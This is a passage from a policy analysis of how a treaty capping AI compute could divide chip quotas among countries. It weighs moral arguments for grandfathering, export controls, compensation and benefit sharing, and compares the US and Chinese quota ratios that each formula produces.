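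Locke's two conditions would exclude some chips from that claim. The first is that buyers leave enough for others. They may not have done so, because demand for AI chips has exceeded supply for some time and one company's order could delay another's. The second condition, against waste, would exclude chips that sat unused in warehouses and chips that governments bought only to raise their quotas.

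Bovens limits the claim to what people took before total use became harmful, whether or not anyone knew of the harm at the time. Suppose negotiators chose a cap of 20 million H100e because they thought a larger stock was dangerous. The world passed that level around the end of 2025 and has since added roughly 30 million H100e. On Bovens's reasoning, those later chips would create no claim to a quota, even if their owners did nothing blameworthy. This adds a moral argument to the practical one for setting the base date in the past, which is the best defence against early buying.

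One might object that early builders have no claim because their chips endanger everyone else. Bovens considers a similar case, in which farms spoil countryside that people from a nearby city use for recreation. He thinks the community could forbid new farms but would have no reason to divide the existing ones equally. The AI case is similar, although a spoiled view is a mild harm compared with those a compute treaty would be meant to prevent.

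Bovens does not defend permanent shares. If Americans emitted 100 times as much per person as Indians before emissions became harmful, he thinks it would be close to madness to fix that ratio forever. The American lead over India in compute per person is even larger, about 300 to one. He says a lake community can reasonably license only the existing boats, because people who miss out can find another hobby, but countries without emission rights would miss out in every part of life. By this reasoning, AI companies' claim to keep most of the world's compute gets weaker the more important they say compute will be to every economy.

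Bovens also uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's story about a village where every well but one runs dry. Nozick thinks that if the owner of the remaining well was merely lucky, that owner may not charge whatever the villagers will pay. An owner who had maintained the well while others neglected theirs might have a better claim. Bovens adds that this kind of claim weakens as heirs take over. With chips it should weaken much sooner, because land lasts indefinitely and a chip lasts only several years. If building a data centre gives someone a claim to run its chips, the claim should end when the chips wear out. This supports the version of the growth rule in which an allowance expires with its chip.

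Basing quotas on existing holdings would also reward governments rather than the companies that invested. Companies such as Microsoft and Google bought the chips, but the US government would receive the quota and could give it to a newcomer. To reward investment, a treaty would have to count chips by owner rather than location and make governments pass the quota on to those owners.

Philosophers overwhelmingly reject even limited defences of grandfathering, according to E-International Relations' *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves*. Meyer and Sanklecha (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, argue that Bovens's Lockean justification fails and offer one based on luck instead. The investment argument looks somewhat stronger for chips than for emissions, but only as a temporary claim.

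### Lawful expectations and the cost of adjusting

People can also have a claim because they made plans under the old rules. Meyer and Sanklecha (2011), in *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*, ask whether people in rich countries can legitimately expect to keep emitting at a high level even though that level is unjust. They think an expectation is reasonable if it describes the present situation correctly and people have no good reason to expect radical change. A sudden belief that the Austrian state will give you €50 million would fail this test. Even when an expectation is reasonable, they hold that a legitimate state may force people to change their ways through legitimate laws.

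A company that bought H100s in 2023 could reasonably expect to run them until they wore out, because no government was close to limiting the world's stock of AI chips. AI companies that ordered chips in late 2026 had less reason to expect this, because many of their own employees and one chief executive had already called for slowing AI development. Nobody had good reason to expect the United States to keep 72% of the world's chips indefinitely.

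So the expectation applies to particular chips for as long as they work. If a fifth of the remaining chips are retired each year, about a third of the original ones would still be running after five years and a tenth after ten. Phasing in new shares over a decade would satisfy most of these expectations. After that, the expectations would not justify any extra quota.

Some expectations deserve more protection than others. Meyer and Sanklecha (2014), in *How legitimate expectations matter in climate justice*, argue that people suffer significant harm when they lose something they have planned their lives around. Meyer and Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *Legitimate Expectations*, would depart from an otherwise just division if frustrating an expectation would undermine someone's ability to plan, infringe basic moral rights or place an extreme burden on them. These conditions more clearly protect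 a patient whose treatment depends on an AI service than a shareholder in a data centre. Meyer and Truccone-Borgogno also think governments should give people notice so that they can adjust. With compute, notice could set off a rush to buy chips. Negotiators could avoid this by announcing a base date that had already passed and giving several years' notice only of the cuts.

Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, defends grandfathering because cutting emissions causes hardship. He imagines two equally rich emitters, High, which emits 10 tonnes, and Low, which emits 5, that must reduce their combined emissions to 10. Equal shares would cut High by 5 tonnes and Low by nothing. A split of 6 and 4 would cut High by 4 and Low by 1, and Knight expects this to cause less hardship overall. If a poor third party joins, it gets more than either, but High still gets somewhat more than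 Low. He therefore treats past emissions as one reason for a larger share, which stronger reasons can outweigh. He argues that this follows from several rival theories of justice, including those whose goal is the greatest total welfare, equal welfare or the most benefit to the worst off.

Knight's real-world example is Australia and Germany, which were about equally rich although Australians emitted twice as much per person. A limit of 6 tonnes per person would cut Australian emissions by 67% and German emissions by 33%. Limits of 8 tonnes for Australians and 4 for Germans would cut both countries' emissions by about 56%, though each Australian would still give up about twice as many tonnes as each German. Knight assumes that poor countries first get whatever they need for development, so grandfathering matters mainly in dividing what remains among rich countries.

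The hardship of adjusting to a cap is a weaker reason to protect American holdings than it might seem. Companies in Europe and elsewhere run their software in American data centres, so part of the hardship from closing those centres would fall on other countries. Leading laboratories use around half their compute for research and development, according to Kokotajlo's Senate testimony. Cutting that half would hurt the laboratories, but nobody would lose a service they already had. Hardship is therefore a reason to protect the compute that now serves users, wherever they live.

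Knight also answers an objection from the philosopher Axel Gosseries, who thinks people deserve no compensation for losing the benefits of an arrangement they should have known was illegitimate. Men, for example, should not get compensation from women when employers stop discriminating in their favor. Knight agrees, but thinks the men who lose most might still have a claim on the men who lose least. He adds that ordinary people in high-emitting countries cannot easily see the harm they do. That excuse applies to a hospital that rents AI services, but not to the head of an AI company who has publicly warned of catastrophe while buying more chips.

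### How countries came to have their chips

The United States has most of the world's chips largely because investors there spent far more than anyone else. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) reports that the country attracted $67.2 billion of private AI investment in 2023, 8.7 times as much as China. But companies in other countries make most of the hardware. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures more than 90% of the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can supply. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

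American buyers paid for their chips, so the suppliers have no further claim on them, but the price didn't include permission to run the chips under a future cap. If permissions were a reward for contributing to the world's compute, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would deserve a good part of them for their part in making the chips, but a rule based on holdings credits only the final buyer.

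Taxpayers also funded some of this investment. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of TSMC's original capital in 1987, and the US Congress set aside $39 billion in 2022 to subsidise domestic chip factories. Many American states exempt data centres from sales tax, and China has heavily subsidised its own chip industry. This public money weakens the claim that companies alone earned the compute, but it gives governments a better reason to hold the quota on behalf of their taxpayers.

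American export controls are a more serious challenge to claims based on holdings. They have restricted China's supply since 2022, so its 10% share reflects American law as well as Chinese investment. Suppose a man with armed guards kept his neighbours' boats off a lake for four years, then proposed to divide the fishing rights by past catches. Locke's theory would not support his claim, because it requires him to leave "enough and as good" for others, and he did not. A quota based on current holdings would likewise make the advantage gained from a temporary restriction a lasting entitlement.

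The controls could have a large effect on shares. If Chinese buyers would have had 4 million H100e without the controls instead of 2 million, and everyone else proportionately fewer, China's share would be 20% and the American share 64%. The true effect is unknown, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have bought or how quickly China would have developed its own chips.

The United States can reasonably answer that a country doesn't have to sell technology to a rival if it could strengthen the rival's army, and that a buyer has no right to goods the seller prefers to keep. If the export controls were legitimate self-defence, the shortage they caused is not unjust. China also caused some of the gap itself, because in 2026 it allowed H200 chips in only case by case, even after the United States had allowed their sale.

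This answer justifies the controls better than it justifies a quota based on them. The United States refused to sell its own goods, but its rules also stopped willing sellers in Taiwan and elsewhere. Its motives were partly commercial. The White House wanted the world's AI to run on American technology, and officials later defended the H200 sales on commercial grounds. Self-defence justifies a restriction only while the threat lasts. A treaty with inspections and a worldwide limit would reduce that threat and so weaken the reason for keeping China's share low. If the treaty did little to reduce the threat, the United States would probably not sign it.

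On balance, the export controls weaken the American claim but don't defeat it, because American companies would have spent most of that money on chips anyway. Negotiators could try to correct China's figure, but they would have to agree on how many chips China would have had without the controls. It would be simpler to give existing chips less weight for every country.

### Paying early builders instead of giving them quota

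If owners deserve something for the chips they bought, a treaty could compensate them with money and divide the permissions by another rule. Under equal shares per person, the United States would have 13.6 million H100e more than its quota. At $20,000 each, a price that allows for a year's wear, they would be worth $272 billion. If the cap equaled the existing stock, buyers in countries with spare quota could purchase them. India could fill its quota with these used chips for about $67 billion, instead of the $84 billion that new H100s would cost.

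A cap below the existing stock of chips is more difficult, because nobody would be allowed to run the surplus. With a stock of 50 million H100e and a cap of 20 million, the surplus would be worth $600 billion at the same price of $20,000 per H100e, whichever formula the treaty used. Governments could charge for permissions and use the proceeds to compensate the owners. Full compensation would take 30 years at $1,000 per H100e a year, or two years at $15,000, not counting interest.

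Compensation fits the investment argument better than a national quota does, because the money can go to the companies that bought the chips. It can also be limited to what they spent, so that they don't profit from a scarcity they did nothing to create. Companies would object that they invested expecting a profit, but nobody promised them one, and a government that changes the law doesn't normally have to compensate investors for every gain they had hoped for.

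Payment also has a moral drawback, because the owners of surplus chips would receive money for stopping something that other countries considered dangerous. Bovens would weigh the claims of early users against the principle that polluters should pay for the harm they do, and a compute treaty could similarly deduct the cost of inspections from what owners received. Money would not solve the security problem either, because the US government would be giving up its lead over China and might not accept any sum for that.

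### Sharing what AI produces

Countries could also leave most of the chips where they are and share what the chips produce. Dennis and colleagues call this benefit sharing. They distinguish between sharing the resources for building AI (such as compute and data), access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. Some supporters want to help poor countries grow, while others want those countries to control their own technology. Powerful states may also use benefit sharing to win partners. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistributing gains and transferring technology with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. That combination would suit a compute treaty, which has to limit chips and still offer something to countries that have few.

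If compute matters only for what it does, sharing services or income is often better than sharing compute itself. Nigeria could use an AI health service long before it had enough electricity to run all the compute a per-person quota would allow. Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries can already use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. But Ereli cites UN figures that put actual AI use near 5% of the population in many low-income countries and at two-thirds or more in rich ones. Poor countries may therefore gain more from electricity, internet connections and phones than from extra chips. Dennis and colleagues likewise recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and useful applications, which carry little risk.

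Benefit sharing leaves the giver in control. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use it to pressure weaker ones, and Ereli describes governments that already trade political alignment for access to chips. A country that wants to govern its own technology would gain little from a service that Washington or Beijing could switch off. Sharing can also increase danger if it gives more people access to systems that can cause serious harm, but so can spreading chips.

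A treaty could make the sharing harder to withdraw by assigning equal shares per person and letting the United States lease the quota it needed. Poor countries would then have a right to the lease income instead of a promise of aid. Leasing would pose a security risk for the United States, but it would bring the two sides of the dispute closer together than any other arrangement.

### Which formula each argument supports

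An equal share per country needs a different moral basis from an equal share per person. Caney distinguishes theories in which individuals hold the basic right to emit from those in which states do. If the right to compute also belongs to individuals, a government only holds it on their behalf, and Malta cannot deserve as much as India, which has far more people. Equality between states is a good reason to give each one a vote or a small minimum quota, but it only weakly supports giving them equal amounts of compute.

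The moral case for allocating compute by GDP is also weak. Larger economies have more uses for compute, but if countries can lease their quotas, the chips will tend to go to whoever can use them most profitably, however the treaty first divides the quotas. Efficiency is then no reason to prefer one formula over another. If countries can't lease their quotas, the case for using GDP is stronger, though it still gives more to people who were lucky enough to be born in rich countries.

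A country's power to block the treaty has no bearing on whether its quota is fair. Bovens compares concessions to such power to negotiating with the Mafia, where nobody calls the terms just but they may prevent a bloodbath. Negotiators might be right to offer the United States a large quota solely because it could block the treaty, but that would not be evidence that the United States deserved it.

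| Argument | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody chooses a birthplace | More equal lives overall, with equal compute per person as one small part | Equal compute as an end in itself |
| Everyone bears the risk | A safe cap and a voice for every country | Any particular division |
| Basic needs | A minimum per person, or services that meet the same needs | Any division of the remainder |
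| Priority to the worst off | More quota or money for poor countries | Equal shares per person |
| Investment | Payment for chips, or temporary quotas for their owners | Permanent national shares |
| Expectations and adjustment costs | A gradual transition | Extra quota after the transition |
| Danger of domination | A ceiling on the largest shares | Equal shares per person |
| Equality between states | Votes and a small minimum per country | Equal allotments |
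| Efficient use | GDP shares, if leasing is impossible | Any formula, if leasing works |

Anyone who accepts several of these arguments will end up with some kind of blend. Bovens would balance respect for early investment against past harm, subsistence, room for poor countries to develop and the avoidance of waste. He expects shares that start very unequal and steadily converge. For compute, this suggests a formula that gives existing chips some weight at first and phases that weight out over about a decade, by which time most of those chips will have worn out. The arguments are much less useful for deciding how large the starting weight should be.

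## How the formulas compare, and whether they freeze today's lead

The table collects the quotas from the worked examples, which all assume that the cap and the world stock are both 20 million H100e. Each cell gives a group's quota in millions of H100e and, in brackets, as a percentage of the chips the group has now. A group with a figure below 100 would keep that percentage of its chips, while a group above 100 would keep them all and could add more.

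| Formula | United States | China | European Union | India | Rest of the world | US quota ÷ China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | 14.40 (100) | 2.00 (100) | 0.80 (100) | 0.20 (100) | 2.60 (100) | 7.2 |
| Equal per country | 0.10 (0.7) | 0.10 (5) | 2.80 (350) | 0.10 (52) | 16.89 (650) | 1.0 |
| Equal per person | 0.84 (6) | 3.44 (172) | 1.10 (138) | 3.56 (1,780) | 11.06 (425) | 0.24 |
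| Market-rate GDP | 5.22 (36) | 3.32 (166) | 3.60 (450) | 0.70 (350) | 7.16 (275) | 1.57 |
| PPP GDP | 2.94 (20) | 3.94 (197) | 2.82 (353) | 1.70 (850) | 8.60 (331) | 0.75 |
| UN budget percentages | 4.40 (31) | 4.00 (200) | 4.44 (555) | 0.22 (110) | 6.93 (267) | 1.10 |
| IMF-style formula | 3.28 (23) | 2.58 (129) | 3.66 (458) | 1.36 (680) | 9.12 (351) | 1.27 |
| Half chips, half population | 7.62 (53) | 2.72 (136) | 0.95 (119) | 1.88 (940) | 6.83 (263) | 2.80 |
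| Chips, population and GDP | 6.82 (47) | 2.92 (146) | 1.83 (229) | 1.49 (745) | 6.94 (267) | 2.34 |
| The same with a 25% ceiling | 5.00 (35) | 3.32 (166) | 2.09 (261) | 1.69 (845) | 7.90 (304) | 1.51 |
| Two-to-one ratio from the H200 rule | 10.9 (76) | 5.5 (273) | 0.80 (100) | 0.20 (100) | 2.60 (100) | 2.0 |
| Plan A | 7.00 (49) | 4.00 (200) | – | – | 9.00 (250), including the EU and India | 1.75 |

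The rule that shares out only growth in the cap, by population, matches the half-and-half blend once the cap has doubled.

### Which results hold up

The most robust result is that the United States loses chips under every formula except grandfathering. This would hold even if the country had only 46% of the world's compute, Wu Hequan's figure for its share of computing of all kinds.

China's gains are less secure because they depend on how its current share is measured. If China has 15% of the world's AI chips, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, it would gain compute under the population, GDP and simple blended formulas but lose some under the IMF-style one, which gives it less than 13%. If it has 21%, as Wu stated, it would gain only under the H200 ratio. A Chinese delegation could use the broader measure to claim a large grandfathered quota, but that measure also implies that China would lose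 compute under nearly every other formula.

The EU's gain under equal shares per person could also turn into a loss if its current holdings were estimated differently. Europe 2031 notes that analysts put Europe's share at 6 to 7% in early 2025. If the EU alone had 6%, it would lose chips under this formula, because it has 5.5% of the world's population. India gains so much under the population, GDP and blended formulas that it would still gain under any plausible count of current holdings.

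Changes in the inputs can also determine whether the United States or China gets the larger quota. With market-rate GDP, the United States stays ahead unless the yuan rises by more than half against the dollar. With GDP at PPP, China stays ahead unless statisticians cut their estimate of its economy by more than a quarter. The World Bank cut its estimate by about 40% in 2007. The IMF-style result reverses most easily. If that formula counted GDP only at PPP, China's raw share would be 14.9% and the United States' would be 14.6%.

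The size of the cap causes the largest reversal. If 50 million H100e existed and the cap were 20 million, China would hold 5 million, more than any of its quotas except the one based on the H200 ratio. Under Plan A, it would have to scrap a fifth of its chips instead of being allowed to double them, and under the half-and-half blend it would have to scrap nearly half. India would still have room to grow under the population, GDP and blended formulas.

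### National shares without a deal

A quota that holds the ratio of American to Chinese compute at 7.2 can leave China better placed than no treaty would, if the ratio would otherwise have risen.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute has fallen over time, to just over 5% at the end of 2025. Its forecast of chip production suggests that the decline will continue. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia ships 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

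Much of Huawei's recent output also depended on foreign parts that will be hard to replace. TSMC made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. They were enough for roughly 1 million H100e, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Chinese companies also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026.

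With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers made that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would be 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e, at most 18% of what Nvidia would make in 2028.

By a rough calculation, this could cut China's share by more than half in a year. Suppose China ends 2026 with 10% of a world stock of 53 million H100e, or 5.3 million. If Chinese manufacturers add another 1.1 million in 2027 and the world stock reaches 137 million, as the extrapolation from past sales suggests, China's share would fall below 5% without imports. To stay at 10%, China would have to import about 7.3 million H100e in 2027, which is 11 times Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled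 into the country by the end of 2025.

Europe 2031 instead expects China's share of the world's AI compute to rise from about 11% to about 15% in 2031. The United States would then have a little under 70%, Europe 5% and everyone else 11%. The Chinese figure is an assumption taken from forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. It measures compute by electrical power, and Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Europe 2031 puts China's present share at 11.5% of the power and about 5% of the H100e, which implies that a gigawatt in China provides about 40% as much computing as one elsewhere. If that ratio stayed the same, 15% of the power in 2031 would be just under 7% of the H100e.

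The efficiency gap may well widen, since Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as their predecessors. If a Chinese gigawatt provided less than about 30% as much computing as a gigawatt elsewhere, China's share of computing, measured in H100 equivalents, would fall below 5% even if its share of power rose to 15%. Both forecasts could therefore come true at once.

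| Outlook without a deal | How it counts compute | US ÷ China now | US ÷ China later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe 2031, for 2031 | Power, by owner | about 6 | 4.6 |
| The same, with today's efficiency gap | H100e, by owner | about 15 | about 11 |
| China adds only its own chips, end of 2027 | H100e, by location | 7.2 | about 16 |

Grandfathering would hold China back in the first two rows and help it in the third. The evidence for the third is stronger, because Epoch AI models the supply of memory and chips in detail, while Europe 2031 assumes the rise. But Epoch AI is confident only until about 2030. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of computing circuits in its AI chips that year, and China may develop its own advanced lithography machines later. A frozen share could therefore help China for several years and then hold it back, so China would have reason to insist on a review date.

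The choice of forecast hardly matters for the other formulas. They all give the United States at most 2.8 times China's quota, which is below every ratio in the table, so they shrink the American lead compared with having no deal.

China would benefit only relative to the United States. Under a cap of 20 million H100e, a 10% quota is 2 million, whereas even a 5% share of 137 million is nearly 7 million. Beijing might accept less compute for a better ratio if it were worried about military balance, but probably not if it mainly wanted AI services for its economy.

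The United States can also change how well China would do without a deal. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that current export controls do not protect America's relative advantage, because they permit sales of chips better than China's own. One such chip, the H200, has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, chip production began to limit how fast the world can add compute in 2026, so a chip sold to China is often one that another buyer doesn't get. The United States could tighten or loosen export controls before negotiations to make a given quota look better to China.

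Europe's prospects depend more on its own policy. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share will rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall to just over 5%, but it estimates that an ambitious policy could raise the share to 15% by 2031, mostly by reducing America's share. A grandfathered quota of 4% would restrict the EU a little under the default forecast and a great deal under the ambitious one. Even 15% is less than the 18% that the EU would get immediately under a rule based on GDP at market exchange rates.

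### Counting chips instead of operations

A quota that counted chips instead of operations would let the American lead grow under the treaty. The Nvidia chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 average about 3.9 H100 equivalents each, and the Huawei chips about 0.6. With equal numbers of chips, a country supplied by Nvidia would therefore have more than six times the compute of one supplied by Huawei.

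Replacement would create the same gap even between countries that started level. Suppose two countries each have a quota of a million chips and fill it with H100s. Suppose also that each replaces a quarter of its original chips every year, since earlier generations of chips were used to train the most advanced models for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. One country buys Nvidia's 2026 range and the other buys Huawei's. After a year, the first has about 1.7 million H100e and the second has about 0.9 million. After four years, they have 3.9 million and 0.6 million, although neither has exceeded its quota. The country that buys from Huawei would have more computing power if it kept its old H100s running for as long as possible.

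The real gap would probably be wider, because manufacturers keep improving their chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip, on paper, to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. Chinese negotiators might still favor a chip count, since China has 18% of the world's chips by number but only 10% by computing power. However, a quota of 18% of chips would soon give China less computing power than a quota of 10% of computing power.

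Under a quota measured in operations, a country replacing a million H100s with Nvidia's 2026 chips could install only about 256,000 of the new chips. Owners might still upgrade to save electricity or get more memory, but they could not increase their total rated compute.

### Why equal quotas need not mean equal capability

Even a quota in H100e measures only the theoretical performance of chips. Epoch AI reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Software also matters a lot. In one comparison, the same rack of Nvidia chips produced almost five times as much output with one program for running models as with another.

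Huawei's Ascend 950DT has more than three times as much memory bandwidth per unit of low-precision arithmetic as Nvidia's B300. Chatbots and agents need memory bandwidth to generate text, so an H100e of Huawei chips could be more useful for running models than its rating suggests, if the software were good enough.

Algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year, according to an estimate cited by Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. If that continues, a country with R times its rival's compute has a lead of roughly

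lead in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(3),

provided that both use the same algorithms and put the same fraction of their compute into their largest models. The present ratio of 7.2 gives a lead of about 22 months. The half-and-half blend gives 11 months, Plan A six and market-rate GDP five. With equal quotas, a country whose algorithms were a year ahead would in effect have three times the compute.

But the actual American lead is much shorter than 22 months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage at about nine to one but the research lead at only a few months, so something other than chips is closing most of the gap.

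Barnett's study partly explains this. He catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, that were used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the operations and hardware used in the original paper's experiments. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit on total operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though researchers might still need many chips to test them.

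By that standard, even Tuvalu, which would get about 24 H100e under equal shares per person, would have enough hardware for half the innovations, though it would still need the researchers. The catalogue omits both innovations that companies kept secret and the compute that researchers spent on ideas that failed. Requirements are also rising, and Barnett projects that the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That is still a tiny part of any large country's quota, so the quotas in the table would not stop the United States, China, the EU or India from finding better algorithms.

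The formulas would affect how fast each country's AI research advanced, because a laboratory with more chips can try more ideas at once. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship held for whole countries, Plan A's 1.75-fold advantage would make American research about 1.3 times as fast as China's.

A country's lead also depends on how it divides its quota. In an older forecast, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the United States has five times China's compute but is only three to six months ahead, because American chips are spread across many companies and uses while China puts most of its chips into one project. Under Plan A's quotas, five American laboratories sharing 7 million H100e equally would have 1.4 million each, while a single Chinese project with half of China's quota would have 2 million.

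China could train very large models without a large share of the cap. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* finds that China has enough chips to match a leading American training run of about 100,000 chips, and possibly to keep up with runs of 300,000 to 500,000. CSIS expects a single run to need millions of chips by 2030 if present trends continue. A low cap would prevent runs of that size everywhere, so even with a modest quota China could stay close to the frontier the treaty allowed.

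A country would also keep the models it had trained before the treaty, and could copy other developers' models. In a distillation attack, a developer sets up thousands of fraudulent accounts with a rival's AI service and trains its own model on the answers. Distilling models, stealing them or stealing research secrets uses little quota, and Parrack warns that any of these could erase the American lead overnight.

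A country can exceed its quota by renting compute abroad if the treaty counts chips by location. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. If Chinese companies rented 500,000 H100e there, China would have 15% more compute than its market-rate GDP quota allowed.

Capability also includes how much AI a country can run, which the quota ratio affects more directly. Parrack calculates that if China used half its compute for research and an American laboratory used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China. Under Plan A's quotas, the same calculation gives 2.5 times as much. Two countries with equally good models could therefore have very different numbers of AI workers in offices or cyberdefence.

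### Keeping the lead, or accepting equality

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies should use their advantage in compute to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI capability by 2028. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the most powerful systems for automated repression and military advantage, and that whoever leads will set the rules for everyone else. It recommends tighter controls on chips and foreign data centres, and stronger measures against smuggling and distillation.

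Anthropic also argues that a close race would harm safety, because companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by the previous year. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they will go best while the United States is far ahead.

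On the rough calculation above, the United States would need three to nine times China's compute to hold a lead of 12 to 24 months. Grandfathering is the only formula in the table that provides this. The half-and-half blend would fall slightly short even if the United States stopped all theft and distillation. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's target has to reject nearly every formula that gives China a better ratio than it has now.

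A treaty would weaken part of the argument, though. If inspectors could verify the cap, neither side could pull ahead by building more data centres, and companies would have less reason to skip tests. The concern about what an authoritarian government might do with powerful AI would remain. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to look for support from other sources, although it doesn't make the argument wrong.

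In September Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He wants AI companies to admit outside evaluators, and democratic countries to coordinate limits and then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, though not necessarily in that order. He thinks the United States can do this without giving up its lead. Parrack likewise argues that the United States has room to slow its research because it has so many more chips. Both plans depend on the advantage that most quota formulas would take away. The United States could more easily accept a limit on the pace of research than a limit on its chips.

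The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues, in reply to Amodei, that risks on the scale he describes need rules that cover more than one group of countries. It calls for a UN process on verification and a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. These proposals would bring more countries into a treaty but would not settle how to divide the chips.

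Some commentators on Plan A think China might accept equality with the United States but never a deal that fixed American superiority. If they are right, China would reject grandfathering, the common blends and Plan A's split. The blend of chips and population that gives the two countries equal quotas would leave the United States with only 22% of its compute. So no formula in the table fits both this view and Anthropic's.

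The commentators offer little evidence about what ratio China would reject. If Chinese leaders expect the ratio to reach 16 without a deal, refusing a ratio of two on principle would mean accepting a much larger gap. They may still refuse if they think the present gap is temporary, or if a formal second place would be harder to defend at home than an informal one. A schedule that moved from today's ratio to equality over ten years would avoid a permanent ranking, but Washington would have to believe that losing its lead would be less dangerous by then.

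### Gains, manipulation and hardware

The last column of the next table totals the chips that groups above their quotas would have to switch off or sell if the cap equaled the stock. It excludes transfers within a group, such as the large cuts the United Arab Emirates would face under equal shares per person.

| Formula | Largest gains | Easiest thing to manipulate | Chips above quota (million H100e) |
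|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | None | Late purchases and false declarations | 0 |
| Equal per country | Small states | Who counts as a member | 16.3 |
| Equal per person | India and other populous countries | Census figures | 13.6 |
| Market-rate GDP | The EU | National accounts | 9.2 |
| PPP GDP | India and the EU | National accounts and price surveys | 11.5 |
| IMF-style formula | The EU and India | Trade figures and weights | 11.1 |
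| Half chips, half population | India and other populous countries | Late purchases and the weights | 6.8 |
| Plan A | Other countries with leverage, and China | The bargaining itself | 7.4 |

No formula does well on all three counts. Dividing the cap equally per person relies on figures that governments would find hard to distort much, but it displaces two-thirds of the world's AI chips. Grandfathering displaces none, but it rewards late buying more than any other rule. Leasing would reduce the disruption under any formula, but it would make the United States depend on other governments.

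Regimes with comparable rules mostly avoided large transfers at the start. The Kyoto Protocol, the EU's carbon market, OPEC and many fisheries began from past use, and the IMF cannot change a member's quota without its consent. The American framework of 2025 did impose equal allotments on about 120 countries, but it set no limit on the United States' own total compute.
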